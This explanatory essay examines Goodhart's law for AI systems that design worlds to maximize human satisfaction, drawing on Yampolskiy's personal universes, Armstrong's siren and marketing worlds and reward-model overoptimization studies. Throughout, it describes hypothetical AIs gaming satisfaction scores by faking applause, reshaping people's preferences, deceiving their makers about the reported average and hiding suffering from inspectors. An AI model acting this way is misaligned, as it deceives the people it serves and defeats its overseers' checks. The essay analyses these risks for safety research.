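# Goodhart risks when AI designs worlds to maximize human satisfaction

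## What a satisfaction-maximizing world designer would measure, and how measures fail

Some proposals for life after superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) arrives have the AI build worlds, often simulated ones, to suit the people who live in them. In the best-known version, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, each person gets their own universe. We call an AI that chooses or continuously adjusts the environment people live in a world designer. A world designer has to rank possible worlds, but it cannot directly observe how well a life is going. It therefore optimizes a proxy measure, a quantity it can observe, in place of what its builders want. The measure may rise while the inhabitants get lives they would reject on reflection.

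In a hypothetical simulated town, four thousand real people live among shopkeepers who are simulated characters. Before going to bed, each resident rates the day from 0 to 10. While they sleep, the AI averages the ratings and makes changes, such as moving the bakery, shortening the winter or making a shopkeeper friendlier. It keeps the changes that raise the average and undoes the rest. After a year, the average has risen from 6.1 to 9.4. The town may have become a much better place to live, or the increase may mean almost nothing, depending on how the AI raised the average.

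### Six candidate targets

The designer could try to raise things other than a nightly rating. One inhabitant, Ines, plays the viola in an amateur quartet. She believes her brother is dead, but he lives in another simulated town.

| Target | What it consists of | What scores highest for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | How good each moment feels while it lasts | The bathhouse, where she does nothing in particular |
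| Reported satisfaction | How content she says she is with a day, or with her life | Concert nights, when the whole hall stands to applaud |
| Engagement | Behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and return visits, as a sign of what she wants | A feud between two simulated neighbours, which she follows for three hours a night |
| Revealed preference | A preference inferred from what she does | A house by the quiet river, which she takes over an equally good one beside the feud |
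| Stated preference | A preference she reports when someone asks | More rehearsals, which she does not much enjoy |
| Idealized preferences | What she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning | Finding her brother |

Engagement and revealed preference are both based on behaviour, and people often confuse them. In Ines's case, engagement measures how much time she gives the feud once it is under her window, whereas revealed preference uses her choice of house to infer whether she wants it there.

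Convenience has strongly influenced which targets people use. Positive psychologists measure contentment or life satisfaction with self-reports and daily questionnaires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Economists switched to studying choices because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, and especially hard to compare between people. Idealized preferences are the least convenient target. Nobody can observe what Ines would want if she knew everything relevant, so the designer would have to infer it.

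The worry about designed worlds usually rests on a further standard called reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a life or an outcome after informed and unhurried thought. Ines might rate every day of the year a 10 and still withhold that approval once she had the facts and a month to think.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the general name for this problem, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they adopted the quantity of money as a more manageable target. As the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but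 Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something. He meant this more or less as a joke and based it on limited observations.

Goodhart gives two reasons why the law holds so widely. First, people who face a target change their behaviour to meet it. Second, the authorities who set the target want to report success, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. A world designer whose builders judge it by the town's average is in a similar position to those authorities.

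The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." British universities still provide examples. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the higher-education think tank HEPI, reports that academics and managers game metrics in ways that include strategic responses to student satisfaction systems. This gaming doesn't require superintelligence, and some of it is defensive, by people trying to survive in a demanding system.

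How much harm follows depends partly on optimization pressure, or how hard a system searches for options that score high on its measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

### Four ways for the score and the goal to come apart

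Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the standard taxonomy in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator with a goal, G, that it cannot act on directly because its knowledge is incomplete. It therefore uses a proxy, M, and accepts only states of the world where M exceeds a threshold. In the town, the regulator is the designer and M is the nightly average.

Suppose the designer tries a thousand small changes, one a night, and keeps the one with the best score. The winner is probably a good change, but it was probably also lucky, like a new arcade that happened to open on the evening a heatwave broke. This is regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If quality and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a change that scores one point above average is on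 average only half a point better. The town still improves, but by less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theoretical problems facing AI systems that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes". Both can be right, because a designer that knows how much luck its scores contain can correct its expectations, but the correction adds no information about which changes were good and which were lucky.

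Extremal Goodhart is a more serious problem. In ordinary towns, people who answer 8 tend to have closer friends and better health than people who answer 5, and the designer learns this pattern. It then looks for a town where everyone answers 10 every night, though its data contains no such town. To create one, it may have to remove every rival, deadline and contradiction that anybody could mind, and there is no reason to expect that high answers would still go with close friendship after that. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned pattern may have been a simplification that was good enough in the middle of the range but wrong at the edge, or the relationship itself may change past some point. Their example of the second is a wind gauge in a gale stronger than it was designed for, where its readings no longer relate to the damage in the usual way. *Embedded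 Agency* adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

Both of these effects arise from selection alone. The designer also intervenes, which makes causal Goodhart possible, where raising the measure breaks its connection with the goal. If the AI moves the bedtime question to the most pleasant minute of each person's day, for example, the average jumps though the days are unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who alters the grades. The break can also be harder to spot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an automatic rater, gives a hypothetical example in which long answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. The rater may then learn to reward length,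 and optimizing against it yields longer answers that are no better.

The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second agent with its own aims. Suppose the designer promises a festival to the street with the highest average, and neighbours start pressuring each other to answer 10. This is a cobra effect, named after the story (Manheim and Garrabrant say "supposed") that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The second agent can also be the AI. If the regulator is the company that built the designer, the designer is the agent it supervises, and may find ways to raise the reported average that the company never intended. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats adversarial Goodhart this way, as a trained system manipulating its own measure. The 2022 paper set this possibility aside because the models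 in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not carry over to stronger models.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically right, since Goodhart was talking about relationships that collapse when they are used for control, and an unlucky draw of noise isn't a collapse of that kind. The first objection matters more for the town, because "adversarial" covers both the residents of a street fibbing to get a festival and an AI deceiving its makers, which call for quite different precautions.

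### What happens to the people

The four variants describe how a statistical link breaks, but they do not distinguish what a designer might do to the inhabitants while breaking it, which matters at least as much for judging a designed world. Three failures recur in real and proposed systems: the score misses something people value, the AI raises the score by deceiving the person who gives it, or the AI raises it by changing that person.

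Nobody asks Ines about her brother, so the designer's efforts to raise the nightly average are unlikely to bring them together. If a fuller concert calendar raises the average, concerts will fill the evenings when she might have learned that he was alive. Her answers are honest and nobody need have misled her, but the score omits something she values. Such gaps may do little harm while the designer still has easy improvements to make. Once those run out, further gains in the score take time or computing power away from whatever it leaves out. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalizing the intuition that leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI uses resources optimally for that goal.

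A designer can raise a person's satisfaction score by giving her false evidence about how her life is going. Ines gives her highest scores after concerts because the audience stands to applaud, so the designer fills the hall with simulated characters who would applaud anything. Her 10 is sincere, because she cares about playing well and thinks she has. In principle, someone could check for this deception by telling her about the audience, giving her time to take it in, and asking for her score again. If the 10 becomes a 3, the designer had been getting its high score by fooling her.

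That check doesn't help when the designer has changed the person. Over the next year, it surrounds Ines with agreeable neighbours who find ambition slightly ridiculous. She gives up the viola, spends her evenings in the bathhouse and answers 10 every night. Nobody has told her anything false, and when she sees the complete record of what the AI did and why, she doesn't mind and answers 10 again. Preference influence is a change in what a person wants that results from the AI's own actions. It makes it unclear whose verdict should count, because Ines would have been appalled a year ago, but the questionnaire records only her current view. Such changes aren't always wrong. Teachers and friends change what people want all the time, and people are often grateful for it, so this failure is harder to define than the other two.

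### Wellbeing and the experience machine

How bad these failures are depends on what makes a life go well. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth and other things that are good only as a means. It sorts theories of wellbeing into the usual three families, a division that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hedonism identifies wellbeing with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories identify it with getting what one wants, which requires that the desire actually be fulfilled. A person who wants to write a great novel and falsely believes she has written one has not got what she wanted. Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that are not merely pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. A hedonist designer would naturally target momentary pleasure,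 and a desire theorist would target some kind of preference. None of the six targets suits an objective list, so a designer who believed in one would have to find a way to measure knowledge and friendship directly.

If a desire theory held that more satisfied desires always make a better life, an AI designing a world by that theory could create cravings in order to satisfy them. In Parfit's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, and anyone who goes without it suffers severely. Taking up the drug would add a satisfied desire to every day, but it is hard to see a reason to do so. In another example, an orphan brought up in a monastery chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Examples like these push desire theorists towards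 counting what people would want if they were better informed. The survey of the field at PhilPapers accordingly allows subjective theories to appeal to the attitudes a person would have "under idealized conditions".

The most famous argument against hedonism concerns a designed world. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You can programme a whole life in advance, with help from businesses that have researched the lives of many other people. Nozick thinks it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, not only to have the experience of it. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes two further machines he considers: a transformation machine,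 which would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce the right effects in the world. He would refuse these too, because he thinks people want to live their own lives "in contact with reality". Ines's town differs from the tank in that her quartet partners and her choices are real. Philosophers have discussed a machine more like her town, whose users make genuine choices and can talk to each other in a common virtual world, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many opponents of hedonism remain unmoved by it.

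A consistent hedonist can reject all of these arguments. On that view, if the bathhouse gives Ines more pleasure over her lifetime than the viola would have, the designer has done well by her, and last year's objections are irrelevant. The hedonist's best reply to Nozick is that our reluctance to plug in comes from common-sense intuitions, and that these are worth having because people who value novels and friendships for their own sake tend to enjoy life more than people who chase enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the experience machine.

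A hedonist would still object to much of what happens in the town. Moving the question to the best minute of the day raises the average without adding any pleasure, and so does neighbours bullying each other into answering 10. If making one spring blissful causes ten wretched years, the designer has failed by hedonist standards, whatever the spring's scores were. And if people do get most of their pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure, an AI that steers Ines towards the bathhouse hour by hour may leave her with less of it than one that lets her keep struggling with the viola.

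## A universe for each person: Yampolskiy's proposal

The hypothetical town has one designer and four thousand residents who want different things. The designer handles their disagreements by averaging, so it may keep a change that makes two hundred people miserable if the others like it enough. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes avoiding such compromises by giving each person a separate simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI would fit to that person alone.

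### Why merging values may be impossible

The proposal is meant to solve value alignment, the task of making an AI act on the goals and values of the people it serves. Yampolskiy splits this task into extraction (learning what each person values), merging (combining the results in a way that everyone can accept) and encoding (building a system that acts on the combination). Researchers have tried several methods of extraction, such as inferring values from behaviour, scanning brains and learning values from literature. Yampolskiy assumes that one of these, a mixture, or some later method will work. He also sets encoding aside.

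Yampolskiy thinks merging people's preferences is the hardest of the three. He argues that our moral preferences still can't be coherently summarized after hundreds of years of work by moral philosophers, and that combining them would probably sacrifice some people's interests. He adds that research on voting supports this, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow and a study of Condorcet's paradox.

The paradox can arise with only three people. Suppose the town has one empty building, which could become a concert hall, a swimming pool or a library. Ines ranks the hall first, then the pool, then the library. Her neighbour ranks the pool first, then the library, then the hall. The baker ranks the library first, then the hall, then the pool. Two of the three prefer the hall to the pool, two prefer the pool to the library, and two prefer the library to the hall. Whichever option the designer chooses,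 a majority would prefer a different one. Arrow proved more generally that with three or more options, every method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of a few conditions that look reasonable.

These results are about rankings, so they don't rule out every form of merging. A designer that knew how strongly each person felt could add up the strengths, as the nightly average crudely does, and would always get an answer. But somebody would still lose, which is Yampolskiy's more basic complaint.

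### Life in a personal universe

In a personal universe, the AI continuously adjusts the surroundings to the user's "Personal CEV". CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and the personal version covers a single individual. The official target is therefore idealized preferences, and an AI that hit it would tell Ines about her brother.

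In Yampolskiy's proposal, a universe can be dangerous and competitive, with challenges that rise with the user's skill, as in a good video game. He doesn't expect people to choose permanent comfort. Someone could live as a king or a slave. The world can be unfair or contain suffering, and its other inhabitants may be simulated characters with no inner life.

A person could live in a simulated universe while their body stays in the physical world, where robots look after it and the simulation supplies everything they sense, or they could become an emulation, a software copy of their mind. Emulations are easier to back up and reset to an earlier state, but people who keep their bodies have a stronger claim to be the same person as before. In both cases, Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing around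 them is real.

Yampolskiy also proposes an undo button that would let people take back actions or experiences they regret. They could visit other people's universes, perhaps playing other characters, and bring home new values. Their own universe would then adapt to those values. Two or more people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values. A shared universe would fit each of them less well than a private one, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

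While the technology is new and the AI still understands its user poorly, people may have to spell out what they want. Yampolskiy takes his example from the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct attempt to word common wishes so precisely that they could not go wrong. Its wish for immortality is a long paragraph that specifies how fast the body must heal and what the wisher must say five times without interruption to die. Yampolskiy considers even this version far from foolproof.

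According to Yampolskiy, personal universes are strictly better than a one-size-fits-all solution for everyone except agents who want others to have a worse fit. That exception looks too narrow. Ines would want to live near her actual brother, who may prefer a universe without her. She wishes him no harm, but she can't have what she wants unless he gives something up. The AI could give her a simulated brother instead, and if she has forgotten that she is in a simulation, she will believe he is her real brother. The same problem arises for parents who want to see their children and for anyone who wants to be useful to real people. A shared universe would help some of them, but it would require merging values again on a small scale.

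### The satisfaction metric

Yampolskiy accepts that someone must measure whether a universe is good for its user. He says the metric should cover both realism and users' overall satisfaction with how the universe serves their values, goals and preferences. He warns that such metrics are "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse", and cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law.

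The AI was supposed to fit the universe to what Ines would want if she were better informed, but a satisfaction metric instead measures how content she is. These match only when the person giving the feedback knows enough. Yampolskiy briefly suggests four sources of feedback, and each can be checked for the three failures: a score that leaves out something Ines values, false evidence that raises the score, and a change in Ines.

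Feedback from inside the simulation works like the nightly rating in the town, and it misses all three for the same reasons. Forgetting that she is in a simulation makes the feedback less reliable still, because every rating she gives then rests on a false belief about where she is. If she agreed beforehand to forget, it is less like fraud, but her ratings are no better informed.

The next suggestion is that users step outside and watch a recording of themselves. This could expose the false applause, but only if somebody also tells Ines how the designer produced it, because a simulated ovation looks the same on film as a real one. It does little to reveal omissions such as her brother, who isn't in the recording. It also fails if the designer has changed her, because the changed Ines is the one watching. Emulation offers a partial remedy that Yampolskiy doesn't discuss. If the system had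 kept a copy of Ines from the year before, that earlier Ines could watch the recording and give her opinion. Her reaction would show how much Ines had changed, but not whose opinion should count.

Users can find omissions more easily by comparing universes. If Ines spent a month in a universe where audiences sometimes sat in silence, she might realize that she had missed honest criticism and become suspicious of the applause at home. Yampolskiy suggests asking for feedback after a user has tried other simulations, potentially all of them. But nobody could try them all. He cites an estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, and visiting a trillion of them for one minute each would take about 1.9 million years. Somebody would have to choose which universes Ines sees. If the designer chose, it could show her poor alternatives to make her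 own universe look good. The visits would also change her. Yampolskiy welcomes this as a way of discovering values, but it makes her later scores hard to compare with her earlier ones.

Peer review by other conscious beings is the most promising of the four. An outside reviewer could know that her brother is alive, find out that the audience is fake and remember what she was like a year ago. But reviewers have their own values. One may think chamber music is a waste of time, and if such opinions affect her score, her universe has to please other people again. Yampolskiy also mentions reviewers inside the same environment, but a universe built for one person may have none unless she has visitors or shares it.

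The undo button could distort any of these measures. Yampolskiy doesn't say whether undoing a bad week would also erase the memory of it. If it did, Ines could never report that week, and her recorded satisfaction would improve each time something went badly enough for her to undo it.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Yampolskiy acknowledges that his assumptions let him set aside some well-known dangers. These include perverse instantiation, in which an AI grants a request literally but in a way nobody wanted, and wireheading, in which a system obtains its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was supposed to reward. He also assumes that the AI is well aligned and won't directly hack the user to inflate the feedback score. He advises against evolutionary competition between universes because it could create conflicts between superintelligent agents that even the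 superintelligence running the physical world could not resolve.

Yampolskiy can reasonably assume solutions to extraction and encoding, since his paper is about merging and he calls it exploratory. But these assumptions remove most of the need for the metric. If the AI had learned Ines's values accurately and served them faithfully, it would hardly need her ratings. The ratings matter when the AI has misread her or her values have changed, but in those cases a high score may not mean a good fit.

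The assumption about hacking rules out only direct tampering with Ines's mind to raise the score. But the AI's ordinary job is to choose her neighbours, her evenings and the difficulty of her music, and these also influence what she wants. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise without any intention to cheat, when an AI compares many versions of her universe and keeps the one that scores highest.

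### Does separation help?

Separating people solves some of the town's problems. The designer can't trade Ines's happiness for a better average, and her neighbors can't win a festival by bullying her into answering 10. Yampolskiy expects a personal universe to be easier to design and safeguard because it is less complex. He also argues that if its AI failed, the damage would be limited to that universe and its virtual inhabitants, so humanity as a whole would be safe.

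That containment works when only one universe has the fault. If every universe uses the same kind of AI and the same metric, a flaw in the metric will affect all of them. If Ines is an emulation, she is one of the virtual inhabitants.

Some merging of preferences also remains, because all the universes run on hardware in the physical world, where another superintelligence has to divide resources among them. Yampolskiy lists this as an unsolved problem. He also worries that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, and about the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world even when nobody can tell it from a real one.

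Separating people into personal universes seems to make the measurement problem worse overall. In the town, other residents limit what the designer can do to any one person. If it fills the hall with flatterers for Ines, it also deceives the cellist, who may want to know how well he is playing and start asking questions. In a personal universe, the cellist is probably a simulated character under the designer's control. The designer can then adjust everything to raise Ines's score, which puts more optimization pressure on her. Her old friends, who would notice that she had stopped playing, live in other universes. They could visit, but a designer that gets its best scores when Ines is content at home has a reason to discourage visitors. The "divorce" option doesn't solve this, since Yampolskiy describes it only for people who share a universe, and someone who has forgotten that there is an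 outside wouldn't think of asking to leave.

### The worlds AI can generate now

Existing systems are nowhere near a personal universe, but several, which their developers call world models, generate scenes that people can move through and alter. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a navigable scene and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. In January 2026, Google opened a prototype to paying users in the United States, with a limit of 60 seconds per world. One purpose was to learn how people will use world models (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). The next version, Genie 4, adds sound and lets users change the weather or introduce characters by typing, but it supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction, and its visual details can drift (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4*). Google began offering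 it to eligible subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a rival with no preset session length, in which several people can control different characters while another user directs the scene. The system's long-term memory is still imperfect.

Google DeepMind sought early feedback on Genie 4 from trusted testers, but neither it nor Runway describes training its model on users' ratings. Other developers do tune world models on predictions of what people prefer. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports training Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model aimed at robotics, against an automatic judge of video quality, after which human voters preferred its videos on average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCompass*, tuned an interactive model on automatic scores for obeying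 the user's controls and for predicted visual appeal. They warn that world models are especially prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to reward, because errors build up as a video continues. In their experience, each score helped stop the model from gaming the other. Scoring short stretches of video is far from measuring whether someone is satisfied with a life, but even these scores leave things out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReward*, note that a judge that rates frames one at a time can give high marks to a video that flickers or whose scenery gradually changes. Their replacement compares short sequences of frames from two videos. It was trained mostly on the judgements of other AI models, and people reviewed a selection of them.

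## Choosing the world that looks best: Armstrong's thought experiment

The people in Yampolskiy's universes mostly judge them by living there. An alternative is to inspect the designs first and build only the ones that pass. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this is very dangerous if the AI searches widely enough, because the world that looks best to the inspectors may be bad to live in.

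### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers let it only design future worlds and submit each one with a plan for creating it. People inspect the worlds, and if they approve of one, its plan goes ahead and works perfectly. The restrictions force the AI to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to submit.

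Armstrong calls everything the inspectors bring to the task their inspection criteria: their values and preferences, how they would explore a world, what statistics they would use to summarize it, and any clever plan for finding out what is really going on. Even thorough criteria are much simpler than a whole world, so the AI can satisfy all of them and fill the rest of the world with misery. Armstrong calls the result a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides something horrible.

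A siren world need not look perfect at first. Suppose Ines is inspecting a proposed town. It seems complicated and slightly wrong, but it interests her, and when she looks closer she begins to understand what she has always cared about in music. Each time she has a doubt, another detail settles it. After a week she feels wiser, and she is sure that the AI understands her values better than she did. But the AI has put the suffering in a part of the world too complicated for any human to follow. Armstrong thinks he would fall for something like this himself.

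Armstrong uses the evil AI only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will come across them, even if whoever runs it has good intentions. He had in mind schemes such as Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, which involves something like this kind of search.

Armstrong grants that good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs both the horrors and the machinery to conceal them. But good worlds also compete with what he calls marketing worlds, which have no hidden evil but where everything serves to impress the inspectors. People in a pleasant town don't keep telling passing strangers how happy they are, so a town where every gesture advertises happiness will probably look better to them. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one looking after happy people who do as they like and the other controlling puppets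 that can appear to feel anything. The second can always make its puppets score higher with an observer. A marketing world might still be a decent place to live, but the search gives no reason to expect it.

Adding checks changes what the search selects for. The town's inspectors might start with a forecast of the nightly average, then run an automated test for hidden suffering, then send somebody to walk around. The search returns whichever world is best at passing all three. If Ines persuades the inspectors to check that families are together, the winning town will have family reunions where the inspectors can see them. Armstrong concludes that the problem is unavoidable, because his inspection criteria already include every check that anyone might add. This seems right for an unlimited search. In a limited one, a check that is hard to fake can still help a lot, because fewer bad worlds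 pass it and the search may not find any of them.

### How good is the top-scoring world?

How much the inspectors should worry depends on what kind of errors their scores contain. The simplest case is regressional Goodhart. Suppose a world's value and the error in its score are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

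expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error).

A world that scores 4 therefore has an expected value of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. Inspectors who took the score at face value will be disappointed, but a value of 2 is still better than about 98 percent of worlds, and a world with this score has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being worse than average. If errors were always like this, choosing the top-scoring world would be sensible, because a higher score would mean a higher expected value.

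Heavy-tailed errors change this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Suppose value is still standard normal, but the chance of an error bigger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Worlds that score at least 3 then have an average value of about 1.3. The average falls to about 0.3 for worlds that score at least 10, and to about 0.03 for those that score at least 100. The chance of a value of at least 10 is less than 1 in 10²², whereas the chance of an error that large is 1 in 1,000, so nearly all the worlds that score this high are ordinary worlds with big errors.

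Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, raising the required score eventually brings the average value of the accepted worlds back to the average for all worlds. If the error is independent of value, its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted worlds instead rises without limit.

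Whether the error is independent of a world's true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad worlds but has a large, normally distributed error for middling ones. These errors have light tails and average zero, yet nearly all the worlds with extremely high scores are middling ones with large positive errors. A marketing world could fit this description if mediocre towns leave more room for a misleading impression than excellent ones.

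So far the top-scoring world has been no worse than average. It can be much worse if scoring well uses up resources that people need for other things. Suppose a designer has 9 units of resources to divide among pleasure, friendship and achievement. The town's value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so the first unit spent on anything does more good than the ninth. The inspectors measure only pleasure, and their score is the square root of the amount spent on it.

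| Units for pleasure | Units for each of the other two | Pleasure score | Value of the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 6.25 | 1.375 | 2.50 | 4.85 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Raising the score from 1.73 to 2 barely lowers the town's value, but raising it by the last half point lowers that value by more than a third. If the designer had ignored the score and divided the 9 units at random, with every division equally likely, the expected value would have been 4.8. No division that uses all the resources has a lower value than the one with the highest score.

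In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a general version of this problem, in which a robot optimizes only some of the things a person cares about. They show that if the optimization settles on a final state, everything missing from the robot's goal will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and free up resources for something in its goal. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers choose as the target, total value eventually drops below where it started.

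In the table, value stops falling at 3 because friendship can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough and the trade-offs keep getting worse. Life in a town can be worse than friendless, because residents can be hated or hunted. A siren world is possible only if something like this can happen, whereas a marketing world requires only the neglect shown in the bottom row.

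### Over-optimization in reward models

Nobody can run these experiments on whole worlds, but developers of language models face a small version of the inspectors' problem. They often train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They then optimize the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) first measured this effect carefully. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. As they optimized harder for the smaller models' scores, the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

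One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure). The true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

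So far, the evidence is against the idea that heavy-tailed errors explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two publicly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, so that answers with big errors in their favour tend to be bad. But they could not search every possible answer, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

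Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how far a limited number of judgements can guide a search. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, and found the amount of searching that gave the best true score for each small model. This best score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealized theory behind the result, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. The theory also implies, roughly, that it isn't worth considering more candidates than there are comparisons. A designer that had a few million human judgements and searched through trillions of worlds would be well past that point.

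A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily help. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges to train other language models to write stories. Their standard for quality was a larger judge trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the larger judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight settings, the models trained by the reasoning judges reached a lower peak quality, as rated by the larger judge. Quality also fell further after the peak, by an average of 130 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, compared with 60 for the verdict-only judges.

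This is probably because training changes the stories. A judge that is accurate about stories written by people may be less accurate about the strange ones a language model learns to write for it, though Raychev and colleagues did not show that this is the cause. They note that earlier studies, including Wen and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025), found that accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

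High scores can also hide a loss of variety. At the point where one of the verdict-only writers did best, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line. All of these experiments use an AI model as the standard of truth, so they don't show what human readers would think. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer, it chose the verdict-only writer's story in 42, close to an even split.

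### Searching less hard

Armstrong proposes limiting the search, for example by satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the highest score. The inspectors could count a world as acceptable if they would call it really great, then pick at random from all the acceptable worlds. These would include siren and marketing worlds, but Armstrong expects other acceptable worlds to heavily outnumber them, because a world needs many details arranged just right to score as high as they do.

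Another way is to take a limited number of random worlds and choose the one that ranks highest. The sample has to be large enough to include a good world but small enough to exclude siren and marketing worlds, because any of these in the sample would rank above the good ones. In reply to a comment, Armstrong supposed that 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world.

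| Random worlds searched | Expected acceptable worlds | Expected siren or marketing worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The smallest search will almost certainly find nothing good, and the largest will almost certainly end in a trap. The middle one will find billions of acceptable worlds and has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding a trap. Armstrong suggested searching only 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds, which is safer still. A reader proposed stopping at the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed this was better. On his figures, there is one trap for every 10²⁰ acceptable worlds, so the chance that the first world to pass is a trap is about 10⁻²⁰. Picking at random from all the worlds that pass carries the same risk.

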